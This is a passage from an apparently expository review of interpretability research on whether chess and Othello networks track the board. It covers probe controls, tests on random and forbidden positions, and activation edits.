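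Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's input layer, the probe got 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random labels, so accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order. Code length ranked them correctly, at 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order for this layer in eight cases, while code length gave the right order in all ten. Code length also separates trained and untrained networks more clearly. On a larger set of sentences, the probe reached 97.8% with trained ELMo and 95.7% with random weights above the input layer, but the code for the random-weight version was about 50% longer.

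Applying this to chess requires comparing the probe's code with a code that uses each square's base rates. Suppose that a square holds its usual content in 95% of 10,000 games and one other content in the rest. Sending the labels takes about 37,000 bits if all 13 contents are treated as equally likely, but only about 2,900 if the base rates are known. Base rates alone therefore compress the labels nearly 13-fold, without any tracking of moves. A probe gives evidence of more than base rates only if its code, including the bits needed for learning, is shorter than 2,900 bits.

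Garg's Othello results fit this view, although Garg didn't calculate code lengths. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got 98.6% of squares right with about 4,700 training positions per square, while a nonlinear probe for black, white and empty needs more data than that to get far beyond 89%. A probe that uses only weighted sums and gets almost every square right after a few thousand examples is unlikely to be computing the flips itself.

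### Training and testing on different games

Control tasks and code lengths show what a probe can learn. To test whether patterns learned from the probe's training games affect its accuracy on unusual boards, an experimenter can keep the network fixed, train one probe on human games and another on random legal games, and test each probe on both kinds of game.

The earlier example of the rook on a1 shows why all four results are useful. In human games, a pattern that is right 90% of the time is too weak to outweigh the 95% base rate, so a probe trained on those games always answers "on a1". If the rook has left a1 half the time in random games, and the pattern is equally reliable there, a probe trained on random games follows the pattern. The two probes would then score as follows.

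| Probe | Tested on human games | Tested on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 95% | 50% |
| Trained on random games | 90% | 90% |

The first probe's accuracy drops from 95% on human games to 50% on random games, although the activations are equally informative in both. The whole drop therefore comes from the probe's own prior. The second probe scores slightly lower on human games, but it relies on the network's activations rather than on a prior of its own.

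In a real experiment, researchers don't know in advance how reliable the activations are, so they have to infer it from the probe's scores. A score is "high" here if it is well above the base rate for the games in the test.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | What a high score suggests | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Human games | The board is readable, but human habits finer than the base rate may help | The network has lost the board, or the probe can't read it |
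| Human games | Random games | Human habits explain little of the probe's success | Either the network or the probe has failed |
| Random games | Random games | The activations contain enough to recover unusual boards | The network has lost the board, or the probe can't read it |
| Random games | Human games | The probe doesn't need human habits, though the network may use them | The network encodes the two kinds of games differently, or the probe's own prior misleads it |

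The most informative comparison is between the two probes on random games. If only the one trained on human games fails, the network contains the information but that probe doesn't extract it. If both fail but do well on human games, the network probably depends on familiar positions, like the masters who could follow real games but not games with illegal moves. If both succeed, habits from human games can't be the main explanation for their accuracy. The probe might still be computing part of the board from the moves, so the controls for probe size are still needed.

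When only the first probe fails, correcting for its training prior can show whether the cause is a misplaced prior or a changed encoding. In the rook example, this probe gives odds of 19 to 9 for "on a1" when the pattern appears. Dividing by the odds in its training games, 19 to 1, leaves 1 to 9, which is the evidence from the activations alone. The rook has left a1 in half of the random games, so the prior odds there are even and the corrected answer is "not on a1". This raises accuracy on those games from 50% to 90%. If the correction doesn't help, the activations are probably different in random games. The method works only if the probe's probabilities are reasonably accurate and still depend on the pattern.

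Li, Nanda, Karvonen, Balogh and their colleagues all tested each board probe on the kind of games it was trained on, so their papers don't show how accurate a probe is on other kinds. Walker and Lyons found that several network designs were close to perfect on human chess games but still differed on random ones, so the missing results could easily change the conclusions.

### Probes that meet unfamiliar data

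Work on language models suggests that when a probe fails on new material, the probe is often at fault. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did much worse on kinds of tasks they hadn't been trained on, especially tasks with long answers. New linear probes trained on those tasks could still do well, so the information was present, but its relation to the activations had changed. The equivalent in the board experiment would be a probe trained on human games failing on random games while a probe trained on random games succeeds.

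*Latent Undertow* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes that read the intent behind a text. The probes scored 0.998 on familiar datasets (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on datasets left out of training. The paper concludes that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and surface features of particular datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

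Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a language model had mixed up which facts belonged together, then tested them, without retraining, on inputs with new vocabulary, new filler text or a different amount of interference. On all six models, the probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did. When two of these changes were combined, it still did better on five of the six.

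A probe's score can also fall on new data because the best possible score is lower. Garg trained networks on a statistical task, then changed the data to reveal less about the hidden quantity being probed. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline rose from 78% to 82%. Othello and chess don't have this problem, because the best possible score is 100% for both human and random games. Only the base rate changes, so it should be calculated separately for each test set.

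A baseline that does well on one dataset can also fail on another. Garg re-examined probes that read whether a statement is true from a language model's activations. On statements comparing two numbers, a guesser that used only the wording was right at least 97% of the time, so a high probe score meant little. The guesser and the published probes were both trained on these number comparisons. When tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the guesser was right 49% of the time, which is chance, while the probes were right 97% of the time.

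## Legal games that people would not play

In a game of random legal moves, the moves still contain all the information a model needs to track the position, but what it has learned about where people usually put their pieces is mostly misleading. Walker and Lyons used random games to test models trained only on games between people.

### A benchmark with two kinds of random game

The Chess-World-Model benchmark has 10 million Lichess games for training. A model receives the moves one at a time and must output the full position after each one. A position counts as correct only if all 75 of the labels described earlier are right.

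These models were shown the correct position after every move of every training game, so this isn't probing. A probe reads a network that learned to predict moves without ever being shown a board. The results show how well a network can track a game when it is trained directly to do so, but not whether a network trained only to predict moves does the same.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The transformer, which is the design behind Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess networks, has access to all the earlier moves each time it produces an output. The recurrent designs keep a running summary of the game and update it after each move.

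Walker and Lyons tested each model on three sets of 10,000 games. The first set contained human games from the month after the training games. The second contained random games that ran until they ended, which took 328 moves on average (counting each side's move separately), compared with 69 for the human games. The third contained the random games cut to match the lengths of the human games.

The table gives the share of positions that the largest version of each model got entirely right. These versions have 35 to 43 million weights. The last column counts only the 64 squares, not the other 11 labels.

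| Model | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length | Full length, squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.25% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.97% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.08% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.44% |

### Failures that human games hide

On human games, the four models' scores are nearly perfect and differ little. On random games of the same length, SLiCE's error rate rises from about one position in 2,000 to one in 29, and Mamba-3's from about one in 10,000 to one in 100. The gap is wider for smaller models. With 17 to 21 million weights, the four models scored between 99.85% and 99.94% on human games, but between 92.51% and 98.06% on the matched random games.

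Scores for whole games show the same thing. The largest models got every position right in at least 98.97% of human games. On matched random games, SLiCE did so in 73.59% and Mamba-3 in 89.38%. The totals imply that random games with at least one mistake averaged between five and nine wrong positions out of about 70.

Unfamiliar moves can't explain the drop. The random games contain exactly the same 1,968 different moves as the training games, and only the sequences and positions are new. A move here means a starting square, an ending square and any promotion.

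Memorised positions don't explain the near-perfect scores on human games either. About 17% of the positions in that test followed a sequence of moves that also began a training game. When Walker and Lyons left those out, the models still got between 99.93% and 99.98% right, and the range was the same when they instead left out every position that had occurred in training. The models could still have relied on patterns that apply to new positions, such as where castled kings stand.

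Human games can also hide a weakness in a model's design. A recurrent model updates its summary by multiplying it by a table of numbers that depends on the latest move. SLiCE's table mixes the numbers in the summary in groups of eight, while a simpler version only rescales each number separately. The largest simple version was 0.6 percentage points worse than SLiCE on human games (99.33% against 99.95%) and 5.3 points worse on matched random games. The simple version had fewer weights, but a smaller mixing model with 18.6 million weights still scored higher on the random games (94.40% against 91.26%).

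Each model in these comparisons had one final training run. The published error margins account for the choice of test games but not for variation between training runs, so small differences between designs may not replicate.

### What the random scores owe to habit

Base rates can explain almost none of the success on random games. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 equally likely positions after one random move each. A guesser that always gave the most common human position would be right in one game out of 400. After 20 moves there are far more than 400 possible positions, yet the four largest models each got at least 99.98% of positions right over roughly the first 20 moves of random games, so they must have been using the moves.

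The few percent that the models got wrong on the matched games are harder to explain. Their tracking may be slightly unreliable in every game, and knowledge of human habits may help them fix nearly all the mistakes in human games. Or they may have learned to update the board very well in common situations and less well in rare ones, because they had less practice with those. In the second case, they might not be using priors to fill in squares at all.

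As with the blindfold chess players' errors, which pieces appear on the wrong squares could help to separate these explanations. A white king shown on g1 in a random game where it never went there would suggest habits from human games, while a piece still shown on an unusual square after it has moved away would suggest a missed update.

A model trained on random games would also be a useful comparison. If it made just as many mistakes on random games, they might be harder to follow, perhaps because they contain different numbers of captures, promotions and other special moves. Walker and Lyons suggest testing castling, en passant and promotion separately for a similar reason.

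### Rare positions and long games

Gated DeltaNet is the clearest example of why length matters. It came second on the matched random games, with 98.71%, and last on the full-length ones, with 61.19%. Someone who saw only the full-length results might conclude that it relied on human habits more than the other models did.

Much of Gated DeltaNet's trouble came from the two counters in a chess position, which track the move number and how long it has been since the last capture or pawn move. It got both right in only 65.92% of positions in the full-length games, compared with 84.77% to 86.99% for the other models. When only the squares were scored, it came second again.

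The next table shows how the share of entirely correct positions changes during the full-length random games.

| Moves played, both sides | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
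| 500–520 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gated DeltaNet collapsed somewhere between 180 and 240 moves. But between 240 and 260 moves it still got 98.60% of individual labels right, or about one wrong label out of the 75 in each position. That would fit a model that still tracked most of the board correctly but had the wrong move number. The models output each counter by choosing among 256 values for each of its two bytes, so they need training examples of the higher values, and human games rarely last long enough to provide many.

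By move 500, no model gets a whole position right, although each still gets between 93% and 97% of the labels right. We can't infer much from these errors about whether the models rely on typical piece placement, because a 500-move game between two people might cause the same problem.

Scores also fall on the length-matched random games, so length explains only part of the drop. But comparing human games with full-length random ones changes both the length and how the moves are chosen, and here it even changes the ranking. Matching the lengths is imperfect, because only random games that last long enough can be cut to a given length, and cutting removes their endings, but it does remove the largest difference between the two sets.

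### Leaving an opening out of training

Another way to make legal games unfamiliar is to keep some of them out of the training data. In the Othello experiment mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, and the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

This is a hard test for a base-rate guesser right after the opening. A guesser trained only on the three remaining openings, in equal numbers, would predict after one move that C5 is empty, D5 is white and E4 is black, since two of those three openings flip E4. If the first move was C5, all three predictions are wrong. None of the network's training games began with C5, although C5 could be played later in them.

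The test becomes easier as the game goes on. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board, and Li and colleagues point out that some boards from the missing games may still occur in training. The opening probably has little effect on what each square usually holds thirty random moves later. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the model relying on what each square usually holds than against it relying on memorised games.

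The test also measures the network's moves instead of its knowledge of the board. The network needs only one legal move to pass, so it can be unsure about part of the board and play somewhere else.

### Asking about a different piece

Toshniwal and colleagues used ordinary games but changed what they asked the network. Their notation puts a move's starting square first, so if they give the network part of a game followed by f1, it has to continue with a square that the piece on f1 could move to. If that piece is a bishop and the network answers g1, it seems not to be tracking what is on f1.

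The best network had trained on 200,000 games. When the experimenters gave it the square of the piece that the player moved next in the real game, it named a legal ending square 97.7% of the time. When they gave it the square of another piece that could legally move, it did so 91.9% of the time. The test left out pawns and used 1,000 positions after 51 to 100 moves, none reached by a sequence of moves in the training data.

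The drop might mean that the network tracks pieces better when they are about to matter, but a second test suggests that it usually tracks the locations of the other pieces too. Toshniwal and colleagues trained another network on games in which 15% of the moves also named the piece, so that when given a letter such as N, it would name a knight's square. It named a correct square every time for the kind of piece that moved next in the real game, and 99.6% of the time for other kinds. It made far more mistakes about where a piece could go, with its accuracy on the ending-square test falling from 97.0% to 93.1%.

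Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's training on human games. Those games contain sensible moves, and a piece that the player left alone may have had no sensible move available. The network must then predict a move that people would rarely play. A third version of the network supports part of this explanation. It received the name of the piece with every move, including the one it had to complete, so it didn't need to work out what the piece was. Its score still fell from 98.2% to 95.2%.

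The remaining errors may come from losing track of other pieces that block the way, or from poor knowledge of unusual moves. When trained on only 15,000 games, the network that could name squares also got fewer locations right (91.3% for the piece type about to move and 89.3% for other types), so some of the errors at that stage clearly came from failing to locate pieces.

This design has an advantage over random games because the position is the same in both versions of the question and only the last symbol differs. But it doesn't select for pieces on atypical squares. If the letter is K and the white king is on g1, a model can also get the right answer from habit.

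### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen had the chess networks play 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 that began with 20 random moves. The win rates below count a draw as half a win. The last column shows the effect of adding a "skill direction" to the networks' activations.

| Network | Normal start | Random start | Random start with skill direction |
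|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

The fall from 69.6% to 16.7% could occur even if the network tracked the board perfectly. Karvonen's networks were trained to predict people's next moves, and the training games include weak players. Twenty random moves look like very bad chess. If the network estimates from them that the players' skill is low, its most accurate prediction is another weak move.

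Karvonen tested this idea with a skill probe trained to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. The probe was about 90% accurate on human games, and it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low skill. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the probe had only two possible outputs and had not been trained on such games, so it might have classified them as low skill for some reason unrelated to skill.

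The skill direction is better evidence. To find it, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference to the activations pushes the network towards predicting strong moves. With a normal start, this raised the larger network's win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. With a random start, it recovered half of the larger network's drop in win rate and 46% of the smaller one's.

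The added numbers are the same in every game, so they contain no information about where the pieces are in this one. If the network plays much better with them, it must already have had enough information about the board to do so. That leaves about half of the loss unexplained. The network may have lost track of some pieces, or the skill direction may be too crude to undo the whole effect.

Unlucky starting positions probably don't explain the drop in win rate. Twenty random moves should harm both sides about equally, and if their only effect were to give one side a winning position, they would push each network's win rate towards 50%. The smaller network's win rate fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

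A test that measured only wins would thus confuse a prior about how people play with a prior about where the pieces stand. The network seems to have learned what weak players' games look like and what such players do next, and it can apply that knowledge without guessing where any piece stands. Finding out whether it also guesses the position would require probing its internal picture of the board.

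### Language models that rebuild the position

Researchers can also ask general-purpose language models for the board directly, without a probe. *ChessGPT* (2023), an early attempt, had models convert lists of moves into full board positions. The two baseline models produced text that was consistently less than 10% similar to the right answer, and following the whole board was much harder than following a single piece.

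In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 10,000 real Lichess games, each cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and had it write out the position. To score the result, a program makes four random legal moves from the model's board and checks whether the same sequence is legal on the true board. The score is the share of sequences that pass.

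This score penalizes mistakes that matter for the game. A board missing only a king has 63 of 64 squares (98%) right, but most of chess makes no sense on it. GPT-4o's average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Harang and colleagues caution that the wording of the instructions can strongly affect results like these, and that a model may track a position but fail to write it out.

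People played all these games, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rare positions from the effect of long games. After 50 moves there has been more time to make a mistake, and the pieces are also further from where they usually start.

Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) is stricter. According to Walker and Lyons, it tests whether a language model can give the exact final position after a list of moves. They say their Chess-World-Model differs from both earlier tests partly because it uses random games, so neither earlier test shows how well language models do on games that people wouldn't play.

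Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) use unusual positions in *HalluWorld*. They start from Lichess puzzles and by default play 14 random legal moves before asking anything, so that a model can't rely on known games. Most of their chess questions include a text diagram of the board. The memory questions leave the diagram out, so the model has to answer from a long sequence of moves. These memory questions are about captures, so they test only part of the board state. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the model reasons before answering and when it doesn't.

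| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.3% | 75.0% |

The percentages imply 48 questions per model, so GPT-5.5 could have a true error rate of up to about 6% despite its perfect score. Even so, the best models can answer questions about games that include random moves, so they don't need familiar positions, at least when they can reason at length.

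That condition matters for probing because a model that reasons in text can write down the position and update it after each move. A correct answer then shows that the model can track the game, but not that its activations held the whole board at any one moment. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had to track the position internally, and it got most of the questions wrong.

A model can also answer wrongly for reasons other than losing track of the board. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 missed only one of the memory questions, but it got 48% wrong when it could see the board and had to judge the position after one or two imaginary moves. Since Liu and colleagues don't compare random continuations with ordinary ones, the error rates don't show how much the unusual positions contributed.

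### The missing probe test

No published study appears to have frozen a chess network trained on human games and measured a board probe's accuracy on random legal games. Karvonen came close, but applied only the skill probe, not the board probe, to games that began with random moves. Li and colleagues probed random Othello games, but their network was trained on such games.

Balogh and Jelasity's opponent, described earlier, took frozen chess networks further from ordinary play by choosing moves to mislead the probes. Their separately trained probes had learned from 50,000 games in the network's training data, so the probe and the network could have learned the same patterns. Moves chosen to defeat a particular probe show how badly it can do, while random moves would show how it does on unusual boards that weren't designed to defeat it.

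A simpler check uses ordinary games but leaves out the easiest squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) did this for a chess network by ignoring empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. The linear probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

A sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once, did much worse on the same check. On the chess network's first layer, where linear probes find very little about the board, it scored 0.52 with the starting squares included and 0.01 without them. Early in a game, most pieces haven't moved, so knowing how far the text has got is enough to reconstruct most of the board.

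The linear probe's 0.98 therefore can't come from listing the starting position, but it could still partly reflect where pieces usually go after they move. For example, a white king that has castled to g1 counts towards the stricter score because it has left its starting square, even though base rates alone would predict g1.

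## Boards that the rules forbid

A network that receives only legal moves never encounters a board that the rules forbid, however strange the games are. To study such boards, researchers can edit the network's activations so that a probe reads a forbidden board from them, feed the network illegal moves, or use a network whose input is a board instead of a list of moves. Editing the activations tests whether the network's moves depend on its internal board. Feeding it illegal moves tests whether it can follow a game that breaks the rules. A network that takes a board as input only has to read the board rather than work it out from moves.

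### Writing a board into the activations

Li and colleagues edit a board by running a probe in reverse. The probe's weights now stay fixed, and the activations change instead.

Suppose Othello-GPT has received the first 20 moves of a game and the probe reads a white disc on E6. The experimenter wants to see which moves the network would predict if that disc were black. The network runs as usual up to a chosen layer and stops there. The experimenter calculates how a small change in each of the 512 activations would affect the probe's error, measured against the desired board, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it:

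x ← x − α × ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of activations, L is the probe's error and α sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the probe reads a black disc on E6, and the next layer runs on the changed activations.

The next layer may undo the edit. The network keeps a separate list of activations for every move so far, and the experimenter changes only the list for the latest one. The other lists still reflect the real game, and later layers draw on them. In one example from Li and colleagues, a disc they had flipped returned to its old colour after the next layer. They therefore repeat the edit after each layer, up to the last. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains the weakness of single-layer edits in the same way, and adds that one layer may be enough to read a board but not to control it.

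To score an edit, the experimenter counts the legal moves on the new board, takes that many of the network's top predictions, and adds up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 boards they classed as reachable by legal play and 1,000 they classed as unreachable, using the network trained on random games. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit.

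The two lists of moves are equally long, so every wrong move in the network's list takes the place of a right one, and any imperfect list has at least two errors. An average of 0.06 errors therefore means that the network's list had no errors for at least 97% of the unreachable boards.

The edits worked best when they started at the fourth of the eight layers. Earlier layers don't yet contain a reliable board. If the edits start too late, the probe reads the new board, but too few layers remain for the model to compute the new legal moves.

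Nanda and colleagues found a simpler method. Their linear probe has a direction in the activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, and adding the right direction at each layer changes how the model represents that square. Flipping discs this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and from 1.99 to 0.11 in positions from the second half of the game.

They also erased discs, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Erasing a disc always produces a board that the rules forbid, because it leaves one disc too few for the number of moves played. After 20 moves, for example, every legal game has exactly 24 discs, and erasing one leaves 23. The network's list of legal moves was still perfect for at least 99% of these boards.

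### From board to move, and from moves to board

Othello-GPT can't have learned from experience which moves follow a board that the rules forbid. When an experimenter edits its activations to represent such a board, its predictions must therefore depend on how the activations represent individual squares. But because the experimenter supplied the board, the edit doesn't show how the network works out the board in an ordinary game.

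A network that filled in its internal board by guessing from base rates, then worked out the legal moves from that board, would make many illegal moves in real games. Yet it would pass the editing test, because changing a square on its internal board would change its predicted moves in the right way. Edits test only how the network gets from the board to the next move, so they can't show whether it worked out the board from past moves.

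Testing that earlier step requires changing the moves. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 Othello positions in which one legal move flips a single disc and another legal move can't affect that disc. They compared the probe's scores for who owned the disc after each move. The scores differed by 14 on a natural log scale, so the odds differed by a factor of about a million. Guessing from base rates would give the same odds in both cases.

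Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also mark which discs the latest move has flipped. When they subtracted this mark for one disc, the network's predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which the disc had kept its old colour. Errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The mark therefore seems to help the network get from the latest move to its next prediction.

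### Does it matter whether a game could reach the board?

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, point out that the program Li and colleagues used doesn't guarantee that an edited board is reachable. In their own experiment, they flipped one disc after 20 moves of a real game and searched exhaustively for a legal game that ended on the new board with the same player to move. Of 1,000 edited boards, 441 were reachable and 555 were not, and the search was inconclusive for the other four.

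Each edit's score ranges from −1, if the predictions still fit the old board, to +1, if they fit the new one. The score covers only the squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. Without an edit, the score was −0.93.

| How the researchers edited the activations | Reachable boards | Unreachable boards |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes a linear probe read the new board | +0.79 | +0.84 |
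| Repeated small steps, using a nonlinear probe | +0.84 | +0.82 |
| Replacement with activations that a second network predicts from the new board | +0.83 | +0.79 |

The results were almost the same whether or not a game could reach the board, as one would expect if the network works out legal moves from the squares by a general method. This also means that the unreachable boards add less evidence than they might seem to. Most boards after 20 random moves are new to the network, so the reachable ones were already a demanding test.

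Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on Othello games with simpler rules, where the edits often failed. In one version, discs never flip. Every game fills in the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. The network has to track which squares are full, but the colours come entirely from the prior. A linear probe reads the board perfectly, even from an untrained network. When the researchers switched a disc's colour, creating a board the rules forbid, none of the three methods changed the predictions as intended, and the scores stayed between −0.93 and −0.97. Nothing in the training games shows what would follow from a disc of the wrong colour, and the network never needed to represent colour separately from the square. The failed edits exposed this problem, which the probe's 100% accuracy had not shown.

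A second version also has no flips, but a player may place a disc next to any of their own, so the legal moves do depend on the colours. The number of moves fixes how many discs each player has, so flipping one disc always produces a forbidden board. All three methods failed at first, with the replacement method scoring −0.03. When the researchers fitted the replacement method only to activations from the move where they made the edit, it scored +0.86 on the same kind of board, so the first attempt had failed because of the editing method, not because the boards were forbidden.

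### Editing networks trained on human games

The Othello results above come from networks trained on random games, where habits are weakest. Karvonen notes that the earlier edits worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. The chess networks learned from many more human games, so they are an important test.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network's predicted move would use, such as a white pawn on c2. Karvonen removed the pawn from the internal board by subtracting the direction for "my pawn" on c2 from the activations at several layers, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Karvonen then drew five moves from the network's predictions and checked them against a board without the pawn. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer network and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the 8-layer network.

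The starting figures are low mostly because the unedited network keeps moving the deleted piece. The edit could therefore raise the score a lot just by suppressing moves from c2. Moves that are legal only if c2 is empty, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2, are better evidence. Without the edit, 0.1% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board. With the edit, 14.6% were illegal on the real board but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board.

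When Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the edit also made the other pawns less distinct on the board that the probe read. This might explain some of the 8.0% of moves that were illegal even on the altered board. Choosing a different edit strength for each move raised the success rate to about 98%, but the search for those strengths used knowledge of which moves were legal, so 98% is an upper limit.

Karvonen didn't sort the altered boards by whether a game could reach them. Many probably are reachable, since a missing pawn usually looks like a capture. The results therefore show that the network's moves follow its internal board, but not that this holds for boards the rules forbid.

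Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their chess networks. Part of their evidence comes from the opponent described earlier, which chooses legal moves to mislead the probe. If a network relied on that board, this opponent should provoke more illegal replies than one playing random legal moves. Instead, it provoked fewer in all 12 networks trained on random games. Against the network trained on next-symbol prediction with 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for the random opponent.

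This is a problem for the view that the networks use an internal board to choose moves. But Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. In Othello-GPT, Brodjian and colleagues found that single edits work best around the middle of the network and fail in the last few layers, which have already begun turning the board into legal moves. A move that makes the last-layer probe misread the board might leave the middle layers' representation of it intact. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would test this.

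### Feeding the network illegal moves

An edit gives the network the forbidden board directly, whereas an illegal move requires the network to work out the board from its input. Using illegal moves is therefore the closest of the three methods to a test of tracking, but the experimenter first has to know the correct board.

Suppose White opens a chess game with e2e5, moving a pawn three squares. The move is illegal, but the resulting board is clear, with e2 empty and the pawn on e5. A prior can't supply this board, because no white pawn is ever on e5 after one legal move.

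Suppose White plays e1g1 while there is still a bishop on f1. The king moves to g1, but e1g1 is also the notation for castling, which would put the rook on f1. Someone has to decide whether the rook moves and what happens to the bishop. Karvonen's networks use ordinary notation, in which even simpler moves can be undefined. If White opens with Nd5, neither knight can reach d5, so the notation doesn't determine which one moves.

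Othello also has both kinds of case. If Black opens in the corner on A1, the new disc flanks nothing, so the board gains an isolated black disc and nothing flips. If Black opens on C4, the disc touches Black's own disc on D4 and again flanks nothing. But C4 would be legal for White, because D4 lies between C4 and the white disc on E4. The move could be read as adding a black disc on C4 and leaving D4 unchanged, or as White moving out of turn, so that C4 is white and D4 flips to white. The second reading becomes quite natural later in a game because, as Cao and colleagues explain, the list of moves doesn't mark when a player has to pass, so the same colour moves twice in a row.

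Othello-GPT sometimes produces such inputs itself. When Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own predictions, 115 contained an illegal move.

They also tested whether a linear probe could detect an illegal move from the activations. They made pairs of games that were identical except for the last move, which was legal in one game and illegal in the other. The illegal moves put a disc on an occupied square, flanked nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. The probe scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A second probe, which also had to classify illegal moves by the rule they broke, was right 78% of the time.

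To recognise an illegal move reliably, the network must have information about the board before that move. Recognising illegal moves is therefore some evidence of tracking, although a guesser that knew only the square and the move number would also beat chance. For instance, playing on C5 at move 50 is nearly always illegal because someone has usually played there already.

The same result makes probe errors after an illegal move hard to interpret. The activations now contain a signal that the move was illegal, which was absent from the legal games used to train the board probe. If the probe gets the new board wrong, the network may have lost track of the position, or it may have marked the move as an error without updating the board. Training doesn't favour either response, because no training game continued after an illegal move.

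Cao and colleagues also measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Over the few moves starting with the illegal one, the shifts tended to be smaller than usual for that point in a game. A detector based on this difference scored 0.68, so it was often wrong. The cause of the smaller shifts is uncertain because the researchers left the rest of each game unchanged. The later moves belonged to what they call "a board that no longer exists", and some may also have been illegal. Reading the board immediately after a single illegal move would avoid this problem.

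Chess masters lost track of Saariluoma's dictated games when the moves were illegal, even though they knew they had to say where the pieces were. A network trained to predict the next legal move was given no such instruction, so its failures are even less clear evidence that it relies on familiar positions.

### Networks that take the board as input

If a network takes the board as its input, an experimenter can give it any board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. The transformer takes as input a line of text that lists the contents of the squares, the side to move, castling rights and similar facts. It learned to output the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best.

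Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce such positions legally, but the network was not trained on them. They then tested the network on these positions and on several kinds of board that no ordinary game can reach.

| Board | Reachable in ordinary chess? | Legal moves |
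|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | Yes | 100% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | Yes, by promotion | 97.2% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | Yes, by promotion | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | Almost none | 96.5% |
| Other rearranged starting positions | No | 97.0% |
| Kings with many white knights and rooks | Some | 90.2% |
| Games of Horde, with 36 white pawns and no white king | No | 96.0% |

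Chess960 is a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns. Nearly all of its starting positions are forbidden in ordinary chess, because the bishops, queen and king can't have moved while every pawn is still on its starting square. The network did about as well on these positions as on the reachable positions with extra pieces.

However, a player could score 100% on the rearranged starting positions by ignoring the back rank and always playing d2d4 out of habit. The pawns are in their usual places, so that move is always legal. The network chose d2d4 or c2c4 in 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions. Its score of 96.5% is therefore weak evidence that it took the back rank into account, even though the rules forbid these boards.

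The boards with many knights and rooks are a better test. Each has one king per side, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights, all placed at random. White starts an ordinary game with two knights and two rooks and can promote eight pawns, so any board with more than 12 white knights and rooks is forbidden. Habitual opening moves help little here, and a random choice among the network's 1,968 possible moves would be legal only a few percent of the time. The network chose a legal move 90.2% of the time, so it must mostly be using the positions of the pieces. That figure covers reachable and forbidden boards together, so it doesn't show whether the forbidden ones were harder.

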